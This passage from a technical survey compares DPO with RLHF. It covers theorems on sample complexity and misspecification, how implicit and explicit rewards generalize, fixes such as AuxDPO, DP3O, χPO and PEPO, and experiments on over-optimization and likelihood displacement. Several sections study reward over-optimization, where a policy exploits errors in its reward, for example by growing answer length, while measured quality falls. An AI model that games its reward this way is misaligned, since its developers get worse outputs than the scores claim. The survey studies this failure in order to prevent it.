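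[ (true reward gap) − (learned reward gap) ]²

where each gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. The error therefore measures how well a method recovers the rewards behind the labeled pairs, and not how good its policy is. Ignoring constants, the result is:

- DPO's error is at least d/n.
- A separate reward model's error can be as low as √(k log d / n) or lower.

The reward model is trained with a penalty that pushes each feature's weight toward zero unless the data support it. This helps because most of the reward model's true weights are zero. Most of DPO's are not, because its probability for the first token must also reflect what the reference model is likely to write second, which in this task involves many more features. DPO therefore has to estimate about d weights, while the reward model has to estimate only the k that are nonzero.

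DPO's bound is the larger of the two when

d/n > √(k log d / n), which means n < d² / (k log d)

The proof also requires n to be at least of order d. If d is 10,000 and k is 10, the result separates the methods between roughly 10,000 and 1.1 million pairs. At 100,000 pairs, DPO's error is at least 0.1 and the reward model's is at most about 0.03. At 10 million pairs, DPO's error is at least 0.001 and the reward model's is at most about 0.003, so either method could have the lower error. An ordinary reward model without the penalty also has an error of order d/n, so the theorem favors neither method with this much data.

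A second theorem compares the policies. RLHF's policy falls short of the optimum by at most order (k log d / n)^(1/4), and DPO's by at least order d/n, with further factors that depend on the data. Without those factors, and with the same values of d and k, RLHF's upper bound is below DPO's lower bound only up to about 48,000 pairs. Nobody knows the real values of d and k for human preferences, so developers cannot use the theorem to determine whether their dataset is in the range where RLHF has the advantage.

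The advantage also depends on the policy generating responses token by token. If a policy chose whole responses at once using the same weighted sum as the reward model, both methods would estimate the same weights and need the same number of pairs. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to train a policy on a learned reward, cautions that the strongest results of this kind come from stylized constructions. It relies only on the weaker claim that a reward is sometimes simpler to learn than the policy it leads to.

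Shi and colleagues tested GPT-2-large with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs and found that a separate reward model did better than DPO's implicit reward as the data became scarcer. This happened whether the labels marked the better response or the safer one.

### DPO as a misspecified estimator

In the three-response example, DPO fails to improve the policy. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can also make the policy worse. An estimator is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data.

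Think of a reward function as a list of m numbers, one for each combination of prompt and response. Every setting of the policy's d parameters produces one such list, its implicit reward. Because d is far smaller than m, these lists form a thin surface in the space of all possible lists, and the true reward probably lies somewhere off it. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO chooses the point on the surface that minimizes

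Σ n(y₁, y₂) · KL( P_true(y₁ beats y₂) ‖ P_policy(y₁ beats y₂) )

Here n(y₁, y₂) is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses, and the sum runs over all pairs. DPO performs a kind of projection: it finds the expressible reward closest to the true one, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. If the true reward is expressible, the frequencies make no difference, because the distance is zero for every pair. Otherwise DPO can't match the true reward on every pair, and the frequencies determine which pairs it gets right.

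Their example has three responses with true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1. A negative θ makes the best response most likely, and a positive θ makes the second-best most likely. In both cases, the worst response's probability is between the other two. The reference model has θ = 0.

Suppose nearly all the data compare the second-best response with the worst. The second-best wins 73 percent of these comparisons, so DPO raises its probability relative to that of the worst. It can do that only by increasing θ, which makes the best response less likely. The table gives the outcomes for β = 5.

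| Training | Probability of the best response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, almost only second-best against worst | 27% | 1.94 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | 36% | 2.03 |
| DPO, almost only best against second-best | 37% | 2.03 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 37% | 2.04 |

In the second row, DPO reverses the order of the top two responses, even though every label comes from the true rewards and the data are unlimited. The reference model gives all three responses the same probability and each appears in the data, so missing coverage is not the cause either. Shirali and colleagues found that when judges disagree about values, DPO's ranking can depend on which alternatives are in the dataset. Here the ranking depends on them even with a single, consistent reward function.

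RLHF avoids this failure only if its reward model is accurate. If the reward model cannot represent the true reward, its fit also depends on how often each pair appears in the data, because training minimizes the same loss over the model's own class of reward functions.

The proposed repair, AuxDPO, gives each response in the training data an extra adjustable number, δ, and adds it to the implicit reward inside DPO's loss. The δ values can absorb the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. Without a constraint, they could explain all the labels and the policy would learn nothing. Gopalan and colleagues therefore require

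E[ δ(x, y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ] = 0

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and the average is over the reference model's responses. When β is large, RLHF's policy depends on the reward only through this kind of average, so a δ that satisfies the constraint has no effect on which policy RLHF would choose. In the example, the constraint forces δ to be the same for the best and second-best responses. The true rewards of 3, 2 and 1 then split into a δ of 2.5, 2.5 and 1 and an implicit reward of 0.5, −0.5 and 0. The implicit reward favors the best response, as it should, regardless of how often each pair appears.

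Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, which contains difficult questions from many academic subjects. The original model answered 25.4 percent correctly. DPO raised this to 27.1 percent, IPO to 31.7 and AuxDPO to 39.3. When they trained on part of MMLU-Pro instead, DPO reached 46.6 percent and AuxDPO 52.0. In another test, which measured how often a model ranked the correct answer above a wrong one, IPO improved a smaller Llama model slightly more than AuxDPO did.

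These experiments do not include RLHF, so they do not confirm that AuxDPO matches it in practice. The theory also describes policies that stay close to the reference model, which requires a large β, but developers often use values of 0.1 or less. Real datasets usually contain fewer responses than the model has parameters, so DPO may be able to fit every recorded pair, and its errors would then appear on other responses.

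### How implicit and explicit rewards generalize

A more direct comparison is to train both kinds of reward on the same pairs and test how often each ranks new responses correctly. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) did this in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained on one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested on new pairs from that dataset and on five others.

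On new pairs from the same source, the two kinds of reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit reward model ahead in 52 percent of runs. On other datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90 percent of the time. DPO's implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percent on average and 7 percent at worst. The explicit model was also more accurate in controlled tests that changed only the prompts, or only the model that wrote the responses.

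The gap is surprising because the two rewards can come from almost the same network. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. An explicit reward model multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results. An implicit reward uses the same hidden representations to compute each token's probability.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to this last step. When training raises the explicit reward of one response, how much the rewards of others rise depends mainly on how similar their hidden representations are, and texts with similar meanings often have similar representations. An implicit reward depends much more on the exact tokens. If judges prefer "I apologize for the delay," DPO raises the probability of those words, but the implicit reward of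 "Sorry this is late" may stay the same or even fall.

Razin and colleagues tested this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback. Explicit rewards were more accurate on new UltraFeedback pairs, including when the responses were paraphrased or translated. On mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. Lin and colleagues had found that explicit rewards did better on nearly every unfamiliar dataset, but those datasets were mostly ordinary conversation, instructions and summaries. Implicit rewards are therefore weaker on some kinds of unfamiliar data but not all, and most clearly when a familiar meaning is expressed in different words.

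Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must be able to write good responses, not just recognize them. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model to tell whether a proposed route through a network of points visits each point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward was correct on 99.3 percent of new examples and the explicit reward on 98.0 percent, yet the model with the implicit reward failed to produce a single correct route. The implicit reward depends on how much more likely an answer is than it was under the reference model, so the model can score a correct answer above wrong ones while still being very unlikely to write it. With β at 0.1, an answer gains a full point of reward when it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, but it remains extremely rare if its original probability was one in a trillion.

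### Preference distillation

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) suggest another reason implicit rewards generalize worse, which is that they are too flexible. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on preference pairs with random labels, which a model can fit only by memorizing them. DPO did so almost perfectly, and its loss on correctly labeled pairs rose. An explicit reward model with the same underlying network did no better than guessing on the random labels. The reward model's output layer has about 2,000 weights, while the layer that produces DPO's token probabilities has about 103 million.

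The test lasted only three passes through the data, so it may partly measure how fast each model memorizes rather than how much it could eventually memorize. The result also seems to contradict Gopalan and colleagues, who find the policy's rewards too restricted. Both can be right, because a policy has too few parameters to fit every possible response but more than enough to fit the few thousand in a dataset.

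The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, DP3O, brings back a separate reward model without bringing back PPO. It first fits an explicit reward model to the preference pairs and uses it to estimate p, the probability that the chosen response would win each comparison. It then trains the policy with DPO's loss but replaces the label, which counts as a probability of 1, with

α + (1 − α) · p

DP3O is ordinary DPO when α is 1, and the policy learns only from the reward model's estimates when α is 0. For a pair that only one person judged, DPO has no finite target for the implicit reward gap. If the reward model estimates that the chosen response would win 75 percent of the time, DP3O's target gap is 1.10 with α at 0. With α at 0.5, the target probability is 87.5 percent and the gap is 1.95. DP3O regains some of the regularization that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues said DPO had lost by removing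 the reward model.

The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The iterative DPO method in the table generates new responses in three rounds and labels them with a reward model fitted to the original pairs. The win rate is the average of two comparisons, one against the model before preference training and one against the chosen responses in the data.

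| Method | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

DP3O closes only about half the gap between ordinary and iterative DPO, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as comparable to iterative DPO. When they replaced the reward model in iterative DPO with DPO's implicit reward, the win rate fell from 72.7 to 66.8 percent. More than half of iterative DPO's gain over ordinary DPO therefore depended on using an explicit reward model to label the new responses. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024. Their model initially won 10.1 percent of comparisons with GPT-4. After two rounds of iterative DPO, it won 13.9 percent when an explicit reward model labeled the responses and 11.1 percent when the implicit reward did.

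An explicit reward model can also do harm. Zhang and colleagues reversed 45 percent of the labels at random, which left very little signal in the data. DPO's win rate fell to 37.6 percent, DP3O's to 39.9 percent, and iterative DPO's to 11.3 percent. Iterative DPO trained its reward model on the bad labels, then used it to label new responses and treated each new label as certain. The noise hurt DP3O less because it kept the reward model's uncertainty. With 30 percent of labels reversed, DP3O had the highest win rate of the three, at 59.6 percent.

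The gains were smaller on larger models. On AlpacaEval 2, after correcting for length, DP3O scored 17.6 percent on Mistral-7B, compared with 15.1 percent for DPO, and 19.3 percent on Llama-3-8B, compared with 18.2 percent for DPO. Zhang and colleagues took the DPO figures from the comparison by Meng and colleagues but left out methods that adjust for response length. One of these, SimPO, had a higher Mistral score in that comparison than Zhang and colleagues report for DP3O.

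### What developers can no longer inspect

Developers can also test a separate reward model before it affects the policy. They can give it pairs of answers that differ only in length, or in whether they agree with the user, and see which ones score higher. If they find a bias, they can retrain the reward model, subtract a penalty from its scores, or average its scores with those of other reward models. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty and expense of this checking among RLHF's problems, but DPO does not make it easier, because there is no separate reward model to check before the policy changes.

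*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which studies what happens when developers correct one bias in a reward, points out that DPO's implicit reward exists only after training. The paper's analysis covers later corrections to that reward, but each correction defines a new best policy, so developers would have to retrain the model to benefit from it.

After training, anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute the implicit reward of any response. As *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes, they can also break that reward down by token, which an ordinary reward model with one score per response does not allow. But a high token score may mean only that the token makes a good ending more likely, because the best policy's probability for a token depends on everything that might follow.

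The dependence on exact wording that Razin and colleagues found also weakens such tests. A low implicit reward for one harmful sentence is weak evidence that a paraphrase would also get one, so a tester would need to try many more wordings than with an explicit reward model. Before training the policy, developers who use DPO could fit a separate reward model to the same pairs to help them find biases in the labels, but the policy could still learn something different from those pairs.

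## Over-optimization without a reward model to exploit

DPO's implicit reward can be wrong about responses outside the training pairs, just as a separate reward model can. In RLHF, such errors lead to over-optimization, a decline in true quality as training continues. Researchers have looked for the same decline in DPO using measurements first developed for RLHF.

### How quality rises and falls in RLHF

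Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the decline with a simulated judge because collecting human judgments throughout many training runs would have cost too much. They treated InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality and used it to label pairs of responses. They trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on about 90,000 of these labels, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with PPO.

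The proxy score kept rising during training, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. The change in the gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1). If a is 1 and b is 0.5, for example, quality peaks at a KL divergence of 7.4 and is back at its starting level by 55. Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its curve had a similar shape but fitted d(a − bd) better.

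Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for a policy of 6 billion parameters as for one of 1.2 billion, so the larger policy did not over-optimize sooner. The KL penalty did not change the gold score at any given distance from the reference model, so it worked like ending training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

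Simple random error in the proxy would not produce such a decline. If the proxy score were the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed, selecting for a higher score would improve quality less than expected but would never reduce it. The decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the policy moves into unfamiliar text.

### Why DPO seemed likely to escape

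PPO reinforces new responses that the reward model overrates. DPO generates nothing during training, so such responses never enter its training data.

Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that the usual definition of over-optimization is also hard to apply to DPO. Gao and colleagues could compare a proxy score with a gold score, but DPO has no separate proxy. In the paper that introduced DPO, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight late drop in their results might be over-optimization.

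### The experiments on Reddit summaries

In 2024 a partly different team, Rafailov and colleagues, tested this directly. They took three open language models from the Pythia family, with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO, IPO or SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. SLiC uses the loss max(0, 1 − βh), where h is how much more strongly the policy favors the chosen response than the reference model does. The loss is zero once βh reaches 1, so it no longer increases h.

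They tried seven values of β for each combination of model and method, in 63 training runs of one pass through the data each. After each run, they generated summaries of 256 new posts and had GPT-4 compare them with the summaries in the dataset. The win rate replaced Gao and colleagues' gold score, and KL divergence again measured how far the policy had moved.

With all three methods, win rates rose as the policy moved away from the reference model, then fell as it moved further. The decline often began well before the model had seen all the training data. The most loosely constrained runs performed best after about 23,000 pairs, a quarter of the data, and got worse as their KL divergence continued to rise.

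Model size mattered more than it had for Gao and colleagues' policies. The 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further at the same β and began to over-optimize almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to over-optimization. IPO did better than DPO and SLiC. It stayed closer to the reference model at the same β, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimization. This supports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument that a finite target makes the constraint more effective, although IPO had scored below DPO in Meng and colleagues' comparison.

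Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fitted the new win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, which they had used for best-of-n sampling, fitted about as well. The fit therefore shows that DPO's quality rises and falls much as PPO's does, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism is the same.

Training statistics are a poor guide to when the win rate peaks. For DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relation to the win rate. IPO showed a weak relation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss was no more useful. To know when to stop, developers have to generate responses and have someone judge them, which brings back part of the work DPO was meant to save.

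### What drives the decline

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimization partly to the many different policies that minimize DPO's loss, some of which give high probability to responses that nobody judged. They also explain why a low β makes the problem worse. The value of a partly written response is β log E[e^(r/β)], averaged over the reference model's continuations. Suppose a partial summary has two equally likely continuations, a judged one with a reward of 1 and an unjudged one that the model overrates at 2. The partial summary is then worth 1.62 when β is 1 and 1.93 when β is 0.1. With a low β, the overrated continuation dominates the estimate, even though the model never generates it during training.

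Since β has no effect on DPO's best policy when labels are unanimous, real runs rely on early stopping, limited model capacity and similar constraints to stay near the reference model. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove that under such constraints, DPO and RLHF can lead to different policies even if RLHF has the correct reward. In a test with three possible responses, they added the same penalty on the size of the policy's output to both methods. The two policies were almost identical without the penalty and grew further apart as it increased. Stopping DPO early may therefore prevent a decline in quality, but it no longer produces the policy described by DPO's derivation.

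### How far the result extends

The Reddit experiments used small, older models, and the main results came from a single model family. GPT-4 was the only judge, and with 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 percent has a margin of error of about 6 points. The humps that recur across models and methods are therefore more convincing than any one point on a curve. Rafailov and colleagues found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a newer model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversation dataset. They lacked the resources to test larger models and did not run PPO on the same data, so their experiments cannot show whether PPO over-optimizes more or less than these methods. In a separate study, Tang and co-authors compared methods that use fresh samples with methods that do not.

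Two years later, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, based on Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3.1, on the UltraFeedback preference pairs, and measured how often AlpacaEval 2's GPT-style judging favored each model over its own starting point. With DPO, win rates for all three models rose for the first few passes through the data and then dropped substantially. The version with the lowest loss on held-out pairs was not the best one, which is consistent with the weak relation that Rafailov and colleagues had reported.

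The decline therefore occurs in models several times larger than most of the Pythia models, and on general instructions as well as summaries. It came later in training than in the loosely constrained Pythia runs, so a developer who trains for a single pass over the data with a moderate β may never see it.

### Longer and longer answers

Length is the best-documented feature that DPO exploits. Park and colleagues used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries and on the Helpful and Harmless conversations. Chosen responses were on average only 8 percent longer than rejected ones in the summaries and 5 percent longer in the conversations. But the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and a lower β made them longer still.

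The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward on answers the trained policy generated. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO extrapolates a small preference for length far beyond the data, as RLHF's reward models do. However, some of this relation is arithmetic, because the implicit reward adds up a log-ratio for every token, and these log-ratios are positive on average for text sampled from the policy. A longer answer would tend to get a higher total even if the policy had no preference for length.

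To correct the bias, Park and colleagues subtract α points of reward for each token and repeat DPO's derivation. The loss becomes

−log σ( βh + α|chosen| − α|rejected| )

where the vertical bars again stand for length in tokens. With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens longer starts with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.5, and a pair whose chosen response is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. Training therefore learns more from cases where judges preferred the shorter answer.

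The correction kept outputs close to their length before preference training. Among runs with the same average length, it improved win rates by close to 20 percent on the conversations and 15 percent on the summaries. On the conversations, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice their original length. The corrected model improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long, and less than 40 percent of the KL divergence.

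*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the problem to DPO's loss, which it proves is sensitive to length. The paper changes how the loss computes a response's likelihood and reports better results with outputs 10 to 40 percent shorter.

Rafailov and colleagues applied the same length correction to the 2.8-billion-parameter model on Reddit summaries, and quality still rose and then fell, which suggests that DPO exploits more than length. They suspect the correction may even have made the decline worse. The corrected model also did worse than the uncorrected one when both stayed close to the reference model.

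The steady improvement on the conversations came from a comparison that used one value of β and a different dataset, so it does not necessarily contradict this. The corrected run also stayed much closer to the reference model, so it may not have reached the point where quality starts to fall. Rafailov and colleagues also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in smaller models and in runs held closer to the reference model. They suggest that a model with limited room to change relies on the simplest features first. A length penalty removes only one of these features.

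### A stronger penalty for unfamiliar responses

A more general fix penalizes any large move away from the data, whatever feature causes it. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for this. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and the logarithm grows slowly. A response that becomes 1,000 times as probable counts as only 6.9 in that average each time the policy produces it. The chi-squared (χ²) divergence, apart from constants, averages the ratio itself, so the same response counts as 1,000.

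The ratio is also a better guide to how unreliable the reward has become. If a reward is accurate on the reference model's responses, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about

√( (1 + χ²) · ε² )

where ε² is the average squared error on the reference model's responses. A low χ² divergence therefore ensures that the reward remains accurate for the policy. A low KL divergence does not, because it can hide a few responses that were very rare in the data.

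χPO changes one line of DPO. It adds the probability ratio to the log-ratio in the implicit reward, and caps the difference between two rewards. The logarithm is still needed because, under a χ² penalty alone, the best policy can assign some responses a probability of exactly zero, and DPO's way of turning a policy into a reward then fails. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about 22,000 times as probable as it is under the reference model, compared with roughly 11 times under χPO's penalty.

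Huang and colleagues illustrate this effect with a safe response that has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of 50 percent. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 0.5 percent. One of them is excellent, with a reward of 1, and the other is worthless, as are all remaining responses. If the dataset has 100 pairs, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in it. The data then contain nothing to distinguish the two, and the model may pick the worthless one.

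| Policy, β = 0.1, after the wrong guess | Safe response | Worthless rare response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| χPO | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

Both methods make the same error, but it affects χPO's policy far less. DPO also makes the safe response less likely than it was before training, even though the data contain good evidence for that response. Raising β to 0.2 would largely fix DPO's problem in this example, giving the safe response a probability of 83 percent. Huang and colleagues therefore construct a harder case in which no β works well for DPO, because low values lead to over-optimization and high values prevent the policy from learning what the data support.

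They also trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the Reddit summaries with both methods. The table gives win rates against a baseline, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

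The two methods perform about equally at the standard setting of one pass with a β of 0.05. χPO does better when training is longer or the constraint is looser. It still lost more than 8 points between the second and fourth pass at the higher β, so in practice it reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it.

### When someone else's model wrote the responses

χPO's guarantee requires that the reference model wrote the responses in the dataset. Developers often use responses from other models whose probabilities they cannot see. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4. Barla and colleagues designed their method, pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization (PEPO), for this case.

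PEPO divides the preference pairs into separate subsets and trains a DPO-style policy on each, using small sets of added weights instead of full copies of the model. After a correction that puts the policies' rewards on the same scale, it takes the lowest probability that any policy assigns to each response, then rescales these values so that they add up to 100 percent. If three policies assign a response 60, 50 and 5 percent, for example, the combined policy uses 5 percent before rescaling. A response therefore gains little when one policy assigns it a high probability because of chance patterns in its subset.

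Nobody can compute the rescaling over all possible responses, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it more often when the others agree. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree. A faster version, which Barla and colleagues used for their main experiments, combines the policies' probabilities token by token.

With two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama, PEPO's win rates rose and then leveled off, whereas DPO's fell. Using more policies hurt the two smaller models because each policy had less data. At each method's best point in training, PEPO beat the starting Llama model in 76.1 percent of comparisons and χPO in 70.7 percent. For Mistral, the figures were 87.2 and 82.8 percent. These figures compare peak quality, so they don't measure how well each method resists decline. Barla and colleagues also report that PEPO improved on DPO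 with a 34-billion-parameter model.

### What the guarantees require

The guarantees for both methods depend on how well the data cover different policies. For any comparison policy π*, let C be the average of π*(y|x)/π_data(y|x) over π*'s responses, where π_data is the distribution that the dataset's responses came from. In the example above, C is 2 for a policy that always gives the safe response and 200 for one that always gives the excellent rare response. With n preference pairs, χPO's shortfall in true reward compared with π* is at most of order √(C/n), ignoring other factors. χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well. DPO's bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even when a good policy is well covered.

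The table adds an earlier method by Liu and co-authors, which combines DPO's loss with the ordinary fine-tuning loss.

| Method | Labels | Source of the responses | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| χPO | Bradley-Terry choices based on the true reward | The reference model | Any class that contains the best policy under the penalty |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss | The same | A source that covers some known policy well | A class in which any mixture of two policies is also a member |
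| PEPO | The same | May be unknown | A separate adjustable probability for every response |

A language model does not meet the condition on mixtures, and Huang and colleagues prove that the combined loss can fail when that condition is not met. PEPO's condition is also unrealistic in practice. Its bound on the number of pairs needed grows with the square of the number of possible responses, and a language model has an enormous number of possible responses. The experiments are better evidence for PEPO than the theorem. Barla and colleagues say the most important open problem in this area is finding a method that works for general policies and unknown data.

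χPO has practical gaps as well. The best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and the bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. Nor can researchers simply drop the Bradley-Terry assumption, as IPO does. For Nash learning's goal, a policy that no other policy beats on average, Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of that policy is not enough for any method that learns from a fixed dataset, even when only two descriptions of the judges' preferences are possible.

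### Wrong labels remain a separate problem

In all three guarantees, the "true reward" is the reward that produced the labels. A method can meet its guarantee and still make the model worse if judges consistently prefer the worse response. In the example from Casper and colleagues, where judges choose the less valuable type A 60 percent of the time, DPO raised the probability of A to 98 percent. At the same β of 0.1, χPO raises it to 92 percent, which halves the average value from before training to 1.25.

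These repairs address missing data, so they cannot detect a mistake that occurs where data are plentiful. Both types are common under the reference model, so the χ² penalty does little to restrain the policy. Splitting the comparisons among PEPO's policies does not help either, because A wins about 60 percent of the time in each subset and the policies therefore agree. Random errors also break the assumption, though with milder effects. If a fifth of all labels are reversed, no response can win more than 80 percent of its comparisons, however much better it is, and the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward no longer describes the data.

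In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model labeled every pair without error by its own standard, and the policies still over-optimized. A policy can therefore exploit gaps in the data even when the labels are accurate. Inaccurate labels are a separate problem, which penalizing the policy for entering those gaps does not fix.

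## Probability that moves to responses nobody judged

DPO training often lowers the probability of even the chosen responses. The loss allows this because it depends only on the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's, relative to the same ratio under the reference model. Suppose both responses in a pair start with a probability of 10 percent, and training lowers the chosen one to 1 percent and the rejected one to 0.01 percent. The chosen response is now 100 times as probable as the rejected one, so with β at 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49. But the two responses together have fallen from 20 percent of the model's answers to about 1 percent, and the other 19 percent has gone to responses that nobody judged.

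### A theorem about which policies each method allows

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give a more extreme case than the earlier example of the joke that nobody judged. The reference model gives two responses a probability of 50 percent each and never produces a third. The dataset contains one comparison, which the first response won against the second. If a and b are the policy's probabilities for these two responses, DPO's loss is

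log( 1 + (b/a)^β )

The loss is zero, its minimum, whenever b is zero and a is not, so a policy that gives the first response 10 percent and the third 90 percent minimizes it. RLHF gives the first response 100 percent. It cannot lead to the 10/90 policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for a policy that produces a response the reference model never does.

Every policy that RLHF can reach on a dataset also minimizes DPO's loss there, but RLHF cannot reach every policy that minimizes that loss. The example proves the second half of this theorem, and the first half follows from the derivation of DPO. The implicit reward of RLHF's best policy equals the learned reward, apart from a constant for each prompt, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward model's loss, which is already at its minimum. If RLHF's best policy exploits an error in the reward model, that policy therefore also minimizes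 DPO's loss.

The second half depends on the third response having a reference probability of exactly zero, which never happens in a language model. If the reference model instead gives the three responses 49.5, 49.5 and 1 percent, the policy that produces the third response 90 percent of the time assigns it a finite implicit reward, 0.61 points above the first response's when β is 0.1. Nobody judged the third response, so a reward model that scores it 0.61 points above the first fits the data as well as any other, and RLHF with that reward model would lead to the same policy. Once every response has some reference probability, the two methods allow the same solutions, at least for networks that can represent any reward and any policy.

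RLHF and DPO still determine the third response's probability differently. If RLHF's reward model scores the first and third responses equally, the best policy produces the third about 2 percent of the time, and only a particular error in the scores would raise that to 90 percent. DPO's loss is the same whether that probability is 2 percent or 90 percent, so the result depends on the path training takes.

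Xu and colleagues also trained small networks on a problem with eight prompts and eight responses. Both DPO and the reward model overrated some responses that were missing from the data. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23. PPO kept such responses rare despite the reward model's errors. The researchers attribute this to the KL penalty on the responses PPO samples.

### Why the data leave so much open

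In their 2024 study of over-optimization, Rafailov and colleagues extend the argument to whole datasets. Each comparison constrains only the gap between two responses, so 100,000 pairs constrain at most 100,000 gaps, while the number of possible responses is far larger. Many changes to the policy therefore leave every recorded gap unchanged, and the set of such changes is called a null space. For example, the policy can make both responses in a pair a thousand times less likely and give the freed probability to a response outside the data.

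Rafailov and colleagues illustrate this with two responses that were compared twice, each winning once. DPO's loss is lowest when the two are equally probable, however high or low that probability is. A policy that gives each of them 50 percent therefore has the same loss as one that gives each a millionth and almost all the probability to a third response.

This proves that bad solutions exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, the researchers used a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each step. The data contained a single preference between two sequences of actions. They first fine-tuned the network on the preferred sequence. DPO, IPO and SLiC then all made both judged sequences less likely and moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. IPO's finite target does not prevent this, because it limits the gap between the two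 sequences but not how far both probabilities can fall.

### When "No" turns into "Yes"

A fall in the chosen response's probability does harm only if worse responses gain that probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall likelihood displacement. They describe it as benign when the responses that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

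They looked for it in the simplest setting they could devise. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen words, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of words. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the chosen word | Notable words that gained |
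|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 96% → 27% | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | "Yes", another form of "no" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 99% → 77% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |

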